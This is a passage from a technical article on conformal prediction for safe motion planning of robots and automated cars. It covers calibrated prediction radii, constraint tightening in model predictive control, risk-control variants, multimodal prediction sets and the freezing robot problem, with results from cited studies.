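For $N=1000$ and δ = 0.05, the right side equals δ when Δ is 0.039. To be sure of 90% coverage in this sense, engineers would calibrate at α′ = 0.1 − 0.039, or about 0.061. The radius is then the 61st largest error instead of the 100th. The exact Beta distribution allows a smaller correction, to α′ ≈ 0.085, so the radius is the 85th largest error. With α and δ both at 0.05, the smallest workable calibration set grows from 19 examples to 59.

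This stronger guarantee needs the examples to be independent, not just exchangeable, because exchangeable runs can all share the same bias. For instance, if an archive comes from one randomly chosen city, adding more runs from that city does not average out the bias.

### Coverage in each kind of situation

A tube with 95% coverage overall can still fail often in a particular kind of situation. Suppose 10% of encounters happen in heavy rain. If the tube contains the true path in only half of those encounters and in all of the others, its coverage is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50%, or 95%. A larger calibration set would not reveal this, because the overall figure is correct.

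If there are only a few situations, each can be calibrated separately. Among 2,000 recorded runs, about 200 would be wet. The radius for rain would be the tenth largest of the scores from those 200 runs, and coverage in rain would be at least 95% on average over calibration sets. Each situation needs at least 19 examples of its own, which limits how many can be calibrated this way.

Without further assumptions, no useful method can guarantee coverage for the exact scene in front of the car, with its particular speeds, distances and road layout. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) credits Vovk, Lei and Wasserman with showing this.

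The proof considers one exact scene and any path the other driver could conceivably take. It compares the real world with one that differs only in that this exact scene occurs with a tiny probability, and the driver then always takes that path. The recordings will almost certainly contain no example of the scene, so they look the same in both worlds. A method that guarantees 95% coverage in every scene and every world must therefore include the path with at least 95% probability. The same holds for every other path, however absurd, so the set at that scene is useless for planning.

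The proof relies on worlds in which behaviour in one scene is unrelated to behaviour in nearly identical scenes. If behaviour changes gradually from scene to scene, a method can learn from similar cases, but its guarantee then depends on that assumption. A more modest approach keeps the overall guarantee and lets the width of the set vary with the scene. Quantile regression, for example, can use a scene's features to estimate a value that the error will stay below with a chosen probability. Conformal prediction then widens or narrows the estimated range until the overall coverage is right.

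*Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (Muthali, Shen and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to traffic. It starts from Trajectron++, a neural network that forecasts each vehicle's acceleration and turning rate, with an estimate of uncertainty. Quantile regression turns that uncertainty into a range for both quantities, and conformal prediction widens the range. A reachability program then computes every position the vehicle can reach with accelerations and turning rates in that range. The resulting set is larger when the forecast is more uncertain, and it excludes positions that the vehicle cannot physically reach.

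The calibration step uses RollingRC, an online method that doesn't require exchangeability. It widens the range by a relatively large amount after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success, so that the share of misses approaches α in the long run. This guarantee gives no probability for the next forecast. The team aimed to cover the three nearest vehicles together with 95% probability, which allows each vehicle a failure rate of about 1.7%, or one miss in 59 forecasts. On nuScenes, a dataset of recorded traffic, they calibrated on the first 13 seconds of each scene. At two forecasts a second, this gives only 26 observations of each vehicle, too few for the long-run guarantee to mean much, so the measured coverage is better evidence.

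In 100 nuScenes scenes, the sets contained all three vehicles 96% to 99% of the time, depending on how far ahead the forecast was. The coverage of the confidence-updating method from *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, which has no conformal step, fell to 82% at one and a half seconds. In 200 Waymo scenes, Muthali and colleagues also measured their sets before calibration and compared them with those of an earlier conformal method by Luo and colleagues.

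| Waymo data | Coverage at 0.5 s | Coverage at 3 s | Average set at 0.5 s | Average set at 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression alone | 96.8% | 80.0% | 42 m² | 2,300 m² |
| With conformal calibration | 99.7% | 96.5% | 61 m² | 3,885 m² |
| Luo and colleagues | 100% | 95.5% | 448 m² | 2,687 m² |

Calibration restored the coverage at three seconds but made the sets about 70% larger. The coverage percentages apply to each of the six forecast steps separately. Misses at different steps can add up, so coverage of the whole three seconds could be as low as 86%.

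In the planning test, the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements while the automated car drove towards its goal. With the scene-dependent sets, the car covered 54% of the distance on average and had no collisions. With the sets of Luo and colleagues, it covered 31% and collided once in 200 scenes, after a very large set forced it into a sharp evasive manoeuvre. Muthali and colleagues attribute the better progress to their small sets at the first steps. Their sets were larger than those of Luo and colleagues at three seconds, but a car that replans as it drives can still move forward if the space just ahead is free.

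## Turning coverage into a guarantee on the plan

A calibrated radius describes how wrong a forecast may be. To make a plan safe, Lindemann and colleagues add this radius to the distance the robot must keep. If a robot must stay 2 m from a person and the calibrated radius for that moment is 1.5 m, the plan keeps the robot at least 3.5 m from the person's forecast position. Control engineers call this constraint tightening.

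### The tightened constraint

Each forecast now needs two time labels. Write $\hat Y_{\tau|t}$ for the position at step τ that the predictor forecasts at step $t$, and $q_{\tau|t}$ for the calibrated radius of that forecast. At step $t$, the controller looks $H$ steps ahead and solves

$$\min_{u}\ J(x,u)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{\tau+1}=f(x_\tau,u_\tau),\qquad \|x_\tau-\hat Y_{\tau|t}\|\ \ge\ d+q_{\tau|t}\ \text{ for }\tau=t+1,\dots,t+H .$$

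$u$ is the commands (steering and acceleration), $f$ is a model of how the vehicle responds to them, and $J$ is the cost. The commands must also stay within the vehicle's limits. When several people are nearby, the distance is measured to the nearest one and the calibration score is the largest error among them, so the same radius applies to everyone.

The proof of safety takes one line. Suppose the person's true position $Y_\tau$ is within the radius of the forecast. By the triangle inequality,

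$$\|x_\tau-Y_\tau\|\ \ge\ \|x_\tau-\hat Y_{\tau|t}\|-\|\hat Y_{\tau|t}-Y_\tau\|\ \ge\ (d+q_{\tau|t})-q_{\tau|t}\ =\ d .$$

If the person's true position stays within the radius at every step, the robot keeps its distance at every step. The position stays within the radius throughout with probability at least 1 − α, so the robot keeps its distance throughout with at least that probability. The same argument works for any safety function that changes by at most $L$ per metre the person moves, with a margin of $Lq$ instead of $q$.

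The proof requires the plan to satisfy the constraint, but not to be optimal. Passing a person on the left and passing on the right are separate solutions, and a numerical solver may find only the slower one. The guarantee still holds if the robot follows that slower plan.

### One plan at the start, or a new plan at every step

Lindemann and colleagues prove the result for two kinds of controller. The open-loop controller computes the whole path at step 0, with $H=T$, and follows it to the end. Each position on that path depends on a forecast from step 0, so the guarantee requires

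$$P\big(\|Y_\tau-\hat Y_{\tau|0}\|\le q_{\tau|0}\ \text{ for every }\tau=1,\dots,T\big)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha .$$

The radii for the last steps are large, so the path has to take wide detours, and there may be no path that satisfies the constraint.

The closed-loop controller uses MPC. Since it follows each plan for only one step, the robot's position at step $t+1$ depends only on the forecast from step $t$. The guarantee therefore requires only

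$$P\big(\|Y_{t+1}-\hat Y_{t+1|t}\|\le q_{t+1|t}\ \text{ for every }t=0,\dots,T-1\big)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha .$$

There are still $T$ forecasts to cover together, but each one looks only a single step ahead, where errors are small.

This proof doesn't use the longer forecasts, but they help the robot avoid situations it can't safely escape. In the running example, the automated car drives at 10 m/s and needs 12.5 m to stop. If it planned only half a second ahead, it would check just the next 5 m. It could satisfy the constraint at every step and still end up 8 m from a turning car, with no safe plan left.

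A later survey, *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), points out that the planner can use the small one-step radii even for distant steps without losing the guarantee. The resulting plans are less cautious, but better forecasts are expected before the robot reaches those steps.

### What the guarantee assumes

The recorded people and the new ones must behave according to the same distribution. If they don't, the calibration still produces a radius and the planner still finds plans, so the output doesn't reveal the problem. Suppose the recordings contain only adults, and 10% of the people in a new place are children who always leave the prediction set. Coverage falls from 95% to 0.9 × 95%, or 85.5%.

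The guarantee also requires that the robot not change how people behave. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) objects that Lindemann and colleagues calibrated on simulations containing only people, whereas real people adjust to a robot's movements. Lindemann and colleagues had already argued that the condition holds approximately when a car drives cautiously enough for pedestrians to ignore it. That is plausible for a car that keeps well away from people, but much less so at a junction, where a driver may wait or go depending on what the other car does.

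The survey cites a result showing that coverage falls by no more than a limit that grows with the statistical difference between people's behaviour with and without the robot. Engineers can compute this limit only if they know how people respond to the robot, although some newer methods recalibrate as the robot's plan changes.

The guarantee also assumes that the vehicle ends up exactly where the model $f$ predicts. If the vehicle brakes more weakly than predicted, it may get too close to the person even when the forecast of the person was right.

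Finally, the closed-loop theorem assumes that the controller finds a feasible plan at every step. If no feasible plan exists at some step, the controller has no command to carry out, and the theorem gives no guarantee for that run. This also weakens the guarantee for the remaining runs. Suppose α is 5% and half of all runs have a feasible plan throughout. Coverage may fail in 5% of all runs, and if all those failures occur in the feasible half, the failure rate there is 10%.

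*Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas, 2024) shows such a breakdown in simulation. A robot had to reach a target by step 20 while avoiding three pedestrians. With the 2023 planner, the target looked safe at step 0, but at step 2 a new forecast placed one pedestrian's unsafe area over the target, and no path satisfied the constraints.

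Their repair keeps the older forecasts in use. They calibrate every forecast in the run together, for each step at which the robot plans and each later step up to the end. With probability 1 − α, all the resulting regions are correct, so the person must be where they overlap. A position is therefore free if at least one forecast so far clears it:

$$\max_{0\le s\le t}\big\{\|x_\tau-\hat Y_{\tau|s}\|-d-q_{\tau|s}\big\}\ \ge\ 0 .$$

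Once a forecast has marked a position as safe, later forecasts cannot mark it as unsafe. The rest of the old plan therefore remains available at the next step. This makes the controller recursively feasible, meaning that if a safe plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step. The method requires a task with a fixed end because the robot always plans through to the end of the task. The survey describes the problem as open for a car that keeps driving and plans a fixed number of seconds ahead.

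Another option is to lower the confidence level until a path exists. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lets the planner choose a separate confidence level $c_t$ at each step and bounds the failure probability of the whole path by the sum of the $1-c_t$. For example, fifteen steps at 99.9% and five at 98% give a bound of 11.5%. The bound assumes that coverage is at least $c_t$ at the steps where the planner chooses that level. If the planner lowers the level mainly in crowded scenes, where forecasts are also worse, the real coverage there may be below $c_t$.

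### The two experiments

In their first experiment, Lindemann and colleagues generated the paths of three pedestrians with ORCA, a program that simulates people avoiding one another. They used 2,000 runs to train a neural network predictor, 2,000 to calibrate it and 500 to test it. The regions predicted at the start were meant to contain the pedestrians at all 20 steps in 95% of runs, and did so in 498 of the 500 test runs, or 99.6%. On these runs, replanning lowered the average value of the objective that the planner minimizes by 11%.

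The second experiment used a junction with four pedestrians in the CARLA driving simulator. The open-loop controller found no feasible plan because the radii for a 30-second run were too large. The replanning controller broke the distance constraint in 1 of 100 test runs, below the 5 that the target allowed.

Lindemann and colleagues say that this confirms their theorem, but the controller they ran differs from the one in the theorem. A 30-second run with two plans a second has 60 steps, but they divided α by 30 instead of 60 because they had only 1,500 calibration runs. The allowances therefore add up to 10% over the run instead of 5%. Dividing by 60 would have made each radius the largest of the 1,500 errors instead of the second largest.

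They also noticed that the radii for a given look-ahead were similar throughout the run, and used the smallest one everywhere. This radius is smaller than the calibration requires at all other times. The simulated car also did not move exactly as the planner's model predicted, so they added slack variables, which let the planner break the distance constraint for a penalty when it cannot satisfy it. The proof fails at any step where the planner breaks the constraint.

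The CARLA experiment therefore tests a practical variant of the method. If that variant failed in 5% of runs, 100 runs would include at most one failure only about 4% of the time, so its failure rate in this simulation was probably below the 5% target. Neither experiment tests the assumption about people's reactions, because the pedestrians followed paths collected beforehand.

### Why plans usually do better than their target

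Coverage is sufficient for safety but not necessary. A run fails only if the person leaves the prediction set and also comes too close to the robot. A pedestrian who walks away from the robot faster than forecast leaves the set harmlessly. In symbols,

$$P(\text{safe})\ =\ P(\text{covered})+P(\text{not covered, but still safe}).$$

If coverage is exactly 95% and only one departure in five brings the person too close, the robot fails in 1% of runs, although it was allowed to fail in 5%.

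Coverage is also often above its target, mainly because dividing α among the steps makes the radii too large. In the simulation by Stamouli and colleagues, with a 90% target, the 2023 method's regions contained 984 of 1,000 test runs. Their own regions were tighter and contained 973, which is still surprisingly high, since a single joint score for each run should give coverage close to 90%.

Other kinds of planner show the same gap. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) cites several studies of chance-constrained planners in which collisions were often much rarer than the theoretical bound allowed, and notes that the planners were overly cautious as a result.

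This unused allowance wastes time. In the running example, a radius $q$ around the forecast extends the space the oncoming car occupies by $q$ in front and $q$ behind. At 10 m/s, a radius of 3 m closes the crossing point for an extra 0.6 seconds per passing car, and a radius of 1.5 m closes it for an extra 0.3 seconds. In dense traffic, this difference may determine whether the automated car can use a gap.

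### Calibrating a loss instead of coverage

Engineers can recover some of this allowance by calibrating the thing they care about. Conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction, replaces the question of whether the set contained the truth with a loss $L_i(\lambda)$, the harm in recorded example $i$ when the planner uses a margin λ. If the loss never exceeds $B$ and never increases with λ, engineers choose the smallest margin for which

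$$\frac{1}{N+1}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}L_i(\lambda)+B\Big)\ \le\ \alpha .$$

The expected loss in a new case is then at most α. The extra $B$ accounts for the new case, whose loss might be the largest possible. If the loss is 1 when the person leaves the set and 0 otherwise, the formula gives the ordinary calibrated radius. With 100 examples and α = 0.05, it allows four misses, so the radius is the fifth largest error, as before.

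To calibrate the plan directly, engineers would set the loss to 1 when the robot comes too close to the person and 0 otherwise. They would run the planner on every recorded encounter with different margins and count the failures. A person leaving the predicted set would no longer count as a failure if the robot still kept its distance, so the margin could shrink until the failure rate approached the target.

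A larger margin does not always make a plan safer, because it can push the robot onto another route, where it meets someone else. *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (2026) addresses this for damaged robots choosing among routes. For each calibration robot, it replaces the loss at a given margin with the highest loss at that margin or any larger one, so the adjusted loss cannot rise as the margin grows. The largest margin always selects a safe fallback with zero loss, so some margin always meets the target. The guarantee covers the planner's choice of a route that had failed in tests, not the physical probability of a fall. It also holds only on average, so a robot with an unlucky calibration sample can exceed the target.

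*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta et al., 2026) calibrates the error in a safety value, a quantity between coverage and the final outcome. The controller computes this value for each command, and it is negative if the command would take the robot towards an unsafe state. The value depends on what the person does next, so the method calibrates the difference between the value under the forecast action and the value under the true one. The robot then makes the smallest change to its intended command that keeps the value above the resulting margin.

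The experiments compared a controller with no margin, one with a fixed margin and one whose margin changed with the situation. The first test was a head-on encounter with one simulated person, repeated 100 times. The second used crowds simulated by a model trained on real pedestrian data, with 100 runs in each of five settings.

| | Collisions, one person | Goal reached, one person | Collisions, crowd | Goal reached, crowd |
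|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 16% | 100% | 38.8% | 96.4% |
| Fixed margin | 0% | 14% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Changing margin | 2% | 78% | 3.0% | 84.8% |

With one person, the fixed margin prevented every collision, but the robot rarely arrived in time. In the crowd, the fixed margin led to more collisions than the changing margin did, possibly because a robot that hesitates stays among moving people longer. The changing margin has a weaker theoretical basis because a neural network trained on calibrated margins estimates it from the current scene, and the guarantee does not cover the network's estimates. Even with calibrated margins, the theorem covers only one time step at a time.

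A probability of failure also doesn't measure how bad a failure is. *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* (Eom and Ersal, 2026) therefore uses spectral risk measures, which are averages that give more weight to the worst outcomes. The best-known example is conditional value-at-risk, which at a level of 0.9 is the average of the worst 10% of outcomes.

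Their loss is the forecast error minus the margin, and they require its conditional value-at-risk to be at most zero, so the margin must be at least the average of the worst 10% of errors. Suppose 90% of the errors from each of two predictors are below 1 m, but the remaining errors average 1.2 m for one and 3 m for the other. Calibrating for 90% coverage gives both a radius of about 1 m, whereas this method gives margins of about 1.2 m and 3 m. The planner adds the margin to the required distance, as Lindemann and colleagues do with their radius. By the same triangle inequality, the worst 10% of outcomes are then safe on average. Unlike a count of actual collisions, this loss also penalizes harmless forecast errors. The method therefore makes the robot more cautious about severe errors but does not recover the unused allowance.

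Eom and Ersal tested it in 1,000 simulated encounters between a vehicle and an oncoming obstacle, using a predictor that was wrong by half a metre in both directions. The comparison planner estimated the same risk from 100 samples of that predictor, without calibration.

| | Calibrated margin | Samples from the faulty predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that broke the risk limit | 6.0% | 52.9% |
| Runs that avoided the obstacle | 100% | 67.5% |
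| Average computing time per plan | 49.9 ms | 104.9 ms |

The guarantee holds on average over all obstacle paths, but the test checked the limit for each path separately, so the 6.0% does not contradict it. The comparison mainly shows the value of calibration data, because Eom and Ersal did not test a planner with an ordinary coverage radius. An engineer with the same data could have noticed the constant half-metre error and corrected the forecast. The guarantee is also approximate, because the weights depend on a distribution of losses that Eom and Ersal estimated from 100 further recordings.

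### When worst-case planning is the best rule

All the planners that use a prediction set guard against the worst future in it. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, ask when this is the best use of the set. Write $u(a,y)$ for the utility of action $a$ if future $y$ happens. The worst-case rule chooses the action

$$a^*=\arg\max_{a}\ \min_{y\in C}\ u(a,y).$$

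Lindemann and colleagues' planner fits this rule if a collision has an extremely low utility and any safe plan has a utility equal to the negative of its cost.

Kiyani and colleagues consider a decision maker who promises a utility in each situation and wants these promises to be as high as possible on average, while breaking them with a probability of at most α. They prove that, for any α below one half, if the decision maker knows only that the set has a coverage of at least 1 − α, no rule allows a higher average promise than the worst-case rule in the least favourable world that fits this knowledge. In such a world, the person may always choose the most harmful future in the set, so the decision maker cannot safely count on anything better. If trustworthy probabilities are available and the goal is the best average result, the planner should maximise expected utility instead.

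Their second theorem shows that if a decision maker knows the true distribution and wants to make the same kind of promise, the best policy is still a worst-case plan over some prediction set. Summarising the forecast as a set therefore need not make the plan worse, but the set has to suit the decision. It should contain every future in which the chosen action achieves the promised utility, including very unlikely ones.

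Suppose the forecast errors for a pedestrian beside the road follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 m in each direction. A circle that contains the true position with 95% probability has a radius of 1.22 m. But a car driving past is at risk only if the pedestrian ends up closer to the road than forecast. The region containing every position up to 0.82 m closer to the road than forecast also has 95% coverage, so the car can pass 40 cm closer with the same guarantee. This region works only for a car on that side of the pedestrian, so the plan and the region have to be chosen together.

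The theory also lets the decision maker spread coverage unevenly, with less in situations where caution sacrifices a lot of utility. In *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) warn that an average guarantee can then hide a dangerous action. Suppose the automated car waits in 80% of encounters, always safely, and drives on in the other 20%. If driving on fails one time in four, the overall failure rate is still only 5%.

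Zhu and colleagues therefore require the guarantee to hold separately for each action, and they calibrate a threshold for each. The thresholds depend on one another because changing the prediction sets changes which encounters lead to which action. Their method needs a finite list of actions, such as waiting or driving on, and does not yet work for a planner that chooses among continuous steering and braking commands. They tested it on two real-world datasets, in tasks such as medical diagnosis, and found fewer failures for each action than with ordinary conformal methods.

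## Why several possible intentions make a single plan too cautious

When a person may do several distinct things, a plan that guards against the worst predicted future can be too cautious for two reasons. First, the set of predicted futures may include space between the person's likely paths that hardly anyone would enter. Engineers can fix this by building the set from several parts. Second, even a perfect set may contain futures that call for incompatible actions, so improving the set cannot remove this problem.

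### One disc for two end points

In a few seconds, a pedestrian will almost certainly be within 1 m of one of two places, which are 6 m apart. A predictor forecasts only the more likely place, but the pedestrian goes to the other one in 10% of cases. To cover 95% of all cases, a disc centred on the forecast must include about half of that 10%, so it needs a radius of about 6 m and an area of about 113 m². Two discs with a radius of 1 m, one at each place, cover nearly all cases with a total area of 6.3 m².

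Moving the single disc to the midpoint would shrink its radius to about 4 m and its area to about 50 m². That is still eight times the combined area of the two small discs, and hardly anyone goes to the middle of it. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Conformal Prediction Using Conditional Random Samples*, illustrate the general problem by predicting where a New York taxi passenger will go. The likely destinations cluster around places such as stations and tourist attractions, and a prediction set in one piece must also include everything between them.

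*Bayesian Conformal Prediction as a Decision Risk Problem* (2026) measures the waste in a simulated one-dimensional problem with two modes and a coverage target of 80%. Two standard methods that always produce a single interval gave intervals with average lengths of 4.82 and 4.67. Sets that could split in two had an average total length of about 2.07.

### Building a set from several parts

Wang and colleagues build the set from random samples. For each calibration example, a generative model draws $K$ possible outcomes, and the score is the distance from the true outcome to the nearest one:

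$$S_i=\min_{k=1,\dots,K}\|Y_i-\hat Y_i^{(k)}\| .$$

The usual rank rule turns these scores into a radius $q$. In a new case, the model draws $K$ samples, and the prediction set is the union of the balls of radius $q$ around them. The coverage proof still holds because it only requires the scores to be exchangeable. Wang and colleagues used 40 samples for most problems and 1,000 for two-dimensional ones. More samples make the set smaller but give it more parts.

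*Forking Uncertainties* (Zecchin, Park and Simeone, 2023) extends this idea to whole trajectories and uses the resulting sets in MPC. Its method can also calibrate for requirements other than coverage. The experiments concern wireless networks, not people. In one, which King's College London (2023) summarises, a base station had to limit its interference with a licensed user while the radio channel changed unpredictably. The station achieved a higher data rate with the multi-part sets than with sets built around a single forecast.

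Tumu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Modal Conformal Prediction Regions with Simple Structures by Optimizing Convex Shape Templates*, need only one forecast. They tested their method on a simulated car that drives straight for half a second and then goes straight, left or right with equal probability. The predictor assumes a constant speed and turning rate, so it doesn't anticipate the turns. The method has three steps:

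1. On 3,333 recorded runs, find where the forecast errors are concentrated and group them into clusters.
2. Fit the smallest ellipse, rectangle or convex polygon around each cluster.
3. On another 3,333 runs, compute a score for each shape and keep the lowest, since a position has to lie in only one of them. Conformal prediction then enlarges or shrinks all the shapes until the coverage is right.

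For a forecast five seconds ahead and a target of 90%, the polygons covered 68.9% less area than a circle. Ellipses covered 66.9% less and rectangles 59.4% less. This test suits the method well because the circle has to reach both turns. The shapes also keep the same positions relative to every forecast, so at a junction with no road on the left, the set would still include a region for the left turn unless engineers calibrated that type of junction separately.

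Recorded data show a smaller and less consistent benefit. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) compares a single box with sets that have one part per mode, all with about 90% coverage. In one pedestrian scene, the volume fell by 9.5 orders of magnitude, but it is measured in 24 dimensions, so this is equivalent to making each side about 2.5 times shorter. In another scene, the reduction was only about 1.2 times per side.

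### What the extra parts cost the planner

The robot must stay clear of every part of the set. For a union of balls, the tightened constraint becomes

$$\|x_\tau-\hat Y^{(k)}_\tau\|\ \ge\ d+q\quad\text{for every }k=1,\dots,K .$$

The earlier proof of safety still works, because the triangle inequality applies to whichever ball contains the person. But the planner has to satisfy more distance constraints. With three people and a horizon of 20 steps, there are 60 constraints with one disc per person, 180 with three discs, and 2,400 with 40 samples. The robot may also be able to pass each part on either side, so there are more routes to compare.

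This is why Tumu and colleagues use simple convex shapes. A set defined by a probability density can take any form, and they consider such sets unsuitable for real-time decisions. Fitting the convex shapes for five time steps took 28 seconds, but engineers do this in advance. Checking whether positions lay inside the finished region took 8 milliseconds.

A smaller set does not always open a new route. In the pedestrian example, a robot that must keep 2 m from people has to stay 3 m from the centre of each disc. The centres are 6 m apart, so the only permitted point on the line between them is the midpoint. If the required distance were 1 m, the robot would have a corridor 2 m wide.

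### A perfect set can still force a stop

Suppose the automated car in the running example has a perfect prediction set made up of two thin tubes. One covers the oncoming car going straight, and the other covers it turning and then waiting on the crossing point while a pedestrian crosses the side road. The automated car should keep driving at 10 m/s in the first case but must stop within 30 m in the second. A single fixed plan uses the same commands in both cases, so it still has to end in a stop.

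If each stop adds eight seconds, a planner given the driver's intention in advance would stop in one encounter in ten, for an average delay of 0.8 seconds per encounter. The fixed plan adds eight seconds every time, and would still do so if the tubes were thinner.

Replanning recovers part of the loss, because the car can speed up again once the other driver has visibly gone straight. But by then it may have slowed down unnecessarily. The gentlest way to stop within 30 m is to start braking immediately at about 1.7 m/s², which slows the car from 10 to 8.3 m/s in the first second. The car could instead have kept its full speed for 1.75 seconds and still stopped in time by braking harder. A planner that penalises hard braking and must plan to stop in every case will choose to brake early and gently.

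Mustafa and colleagues write that braking early for an unlikely future is uncomfortable for passengers and confusing for other road users. They add that a chance constraint may not solve this, because the planner still looks for one trajectory over the whole horizon. With α = 0.05, it cannot ignore a turn that happens 10% of the time. The car needs a plan that branches according to what the driver does, or a way to ask about the driver's intention when someone can answer.

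### The freezing robot problem

In a dense crowd, a robot may find no acceptable path even if it knows exactly what everyone is about to do. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described this freezing robot problem in existing algorithms. Other researchers had tried to prevent it by making forecasts of individual people more certain, but Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that this cannot solve the problem in general.

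His argument starts by giving the planner perfect knowledge of every person's path. Trautman and Patel (2020), in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, present it as a lower bound. With $J(r\mid Y)$ for the cost of robot path $r$ when the people follow paths $Y$,

$$\text{expected cost of any planner}\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_r J(r\mid Y)\Big].$$

The right side is the average cost for a planner that knows the future. A planner with imperfect forecasts cannot achieve a lower average. This cost rises as more people fill a fixed area, because their paths leave less room. A group walking shoulder to shoulder may leave no gap, so the robot has to go around them or stop.

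At the junction, by contrast, perfect knowledge would let the automated car drive on in nine encounters out of ten. Freezing in a crowd persists because the calculation treats people's paths as fixed, whereas pedestrians make room for one another. Trautman therefore concludes that the planner must model this cooperation, though he accepts that better forecasts can prevent freezing below a certain density.

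He first tested this on ten recorded situations from a busy doorway at ETH Zurich, giving each planner the same start and goal as a pedestrian who had walked through the crowd. The planner that ignored cooperation took paths that were on average 6% longer than the pedestrians' own, while the cooperative planner's paths were 2% shorter. Ignoring cooperation therefore led to modest detours in this test rather than complete stops. The crowd had already opened a gap for the real pedestrian, so the test could not show whether people would do the same for a robot.

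Trautman then tested a robot in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology over 488 runs, using several planners and human operators. Trautman and Patel report that the planner that ignored cooperation was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs, compared with 19% of 108 runs for the best cooperative planner.

The comparison exaggerates the difference because the planner that ignored cooperation faced dense crowds more often. With the same mix of crowds, and its observed failure rate at each density, the cooperative planner would have failed in about 32% of runs, making the gap roughly twofold instead of threefold. This correction is rough because the cooperative planner made only five runs in the two densest groups, all of them unsafe. The planner that ignored cooperation also considered only each person's most likely path, so its failures don't show how often a planner with a calibrated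 prediction set would freeze.

Later planners learned to move through crowds by trial and error in simulation. Trautman and Patel tested one of them, SARL, in 181 short runs among replayed ETH pedestrians. It did not freeze, and its paths averaged 8.3 m, compared with 8.7 m for the people it replaced. But in 17% of runs it came within 21 cm of someone, the closest any two pedestrians in the data had passed. The cooperative planner did so in 5% of runs, with an average path of 8.9 m. A robot can therefore avoid freezing by accepting more risk. However, the replayed pedestrians could not step aside, so these figures may overstate the danger of both planners.

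### A rare mode can disappear from the set

A single disc is much too large when the less likely mode occurs in 10% of cases. If the mode occurs in 3% of cases, the opposite happens. With 1,000 calibration examples and α = 0.05, the radius is the 50th largest error. In the pedestrian example, about 30 people now go to the less likely place, giving errors of about 6 m. The 50th largest error therefore belongs to someone who went to the likelier place, and the radius is at most about 1 m. The set contains nobody who goes to the other place, but it still reaches its target:

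$$0.97\times 97.9\%\ +\ 0.03\times 0\%\ \approx\ 95\%.$$

The radius jumps from about 1 m to about 6 m as the frequency of the rare mode passes 5%. Above that threshold the robot is far too cautious, and below it the robot has no protection against the rare mode. If 3% of oncoming drivers turned, a fleet of automated cars would meet 3,000 turning drivers in 100,000 encounters, and a set with 95% coverage could leave out all of them.

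Sets with several parts can have the same flaw, since dropping an unlikely part is an easy way to reduce the area. Tumu and colleagues' program collects the regions where errors are densest until they hold the target probability, here 90%, and fits shapes only to those regions. Three equally likely manoeuvres would all get a shape, but a turn that occurs in 3% of cases may be left out, even though the final calibration would still give the correct average coverage.

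Random samples can also miss a more common mode. If a driver has a 10% chance of turning, ten samples will include no turn about 35% of the time, so the driver turns when no sample predicted it in only 3.5% of all encounters. A set made of small balls around the samples could therefore have 95% coverage and still miss about a third of the turns.

### Calibrating each mode separately

To prevent this, engineers can calibrate each mode separately, as they can for heavy rain, after sorting the examples by what each person actually did. For mode $m$, the score is the distance between the true path and the forecast for that mode. The prediction set is the union of the regions for all the modes, because the planner doesn't yet know which one will happen. If the new case is exchangeable with the calibration examples of its own mode, the rank argument gives

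$$P(Y\in C\mid \text{mode }m)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha\quad\text{for every mode }m .$$

A rare turn then has the same guaranteed coverage as the common straight path. If 60 of 2,000 recorded encounters are turns, the radius for turning is the third largest of the 60 prediction errors on turns, and the radius for going straight is the 97th largest of the other 1,940 errors.

The drawback is that this method needs more data, because the minimum of 19 examples now applies to each mode. With turns in 3% of encounters, engineers would have to record about 630 encounters to collect 19 turns. The stricter minimum of 59, which guards against an unlucky calibration sample, would require nearly 2,000 encounters.

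*Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (2025) shows a benefit and a drawback of treating modes separately. Its method predicts an interval for a safety score. With a coverage target of 90%, the intervals for individual modes met the target in every mode. In one example, an interval that ignored the modes ran from −15 to 5, which did not show which mode was safe. But when a program had to identify the modes, some rarely observed paths got infinitely wide intervals because they had too few calibration examples.

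Someone must also decide which mode each recording belongs to. A driver who starts to turn, stops and then goes straight doesn't clearly fit either group. Sorting by location is easier. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025), for example, reports separate coverage for intersections, roundabouts and lane changes. But a set with 95% coverage at intersections could still miss every unexpected turn there.

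Clustering could reduce the need for labelling by hand. In *Data-Driven Trajectory Prediction via Probabilistic Modes and Constrained Optimization*, Li, Balaci and colleagues (2026) group recorded movements into patterns and calculate the probability that each recording belongs to each pattern. Engineers who used such groups for calibration would have to fix the grouping rule on separate data, and the guarantee would apply to the groups the program found. If the program grouped the rare turns with ordinary driving, those turns would again have no guarantee of their own.

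Even with correct labels, calibrating each mode makes a single plan more cautious. The turn that occurs in 3% of encounters is now always in the prediction set, so the fixed plan has to end in a stop even in the 97% of encounters where the turn doesn't occur.

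## Building a plan that branches

A contingency plan can have the car stop if the oncoming driver turns and maintain its speed if the driver goes straight. The planner has to compute both branches together with the first segment they share, because the car will already have driven that segment by the time the driver's choice is clear.

### The optimisation problem

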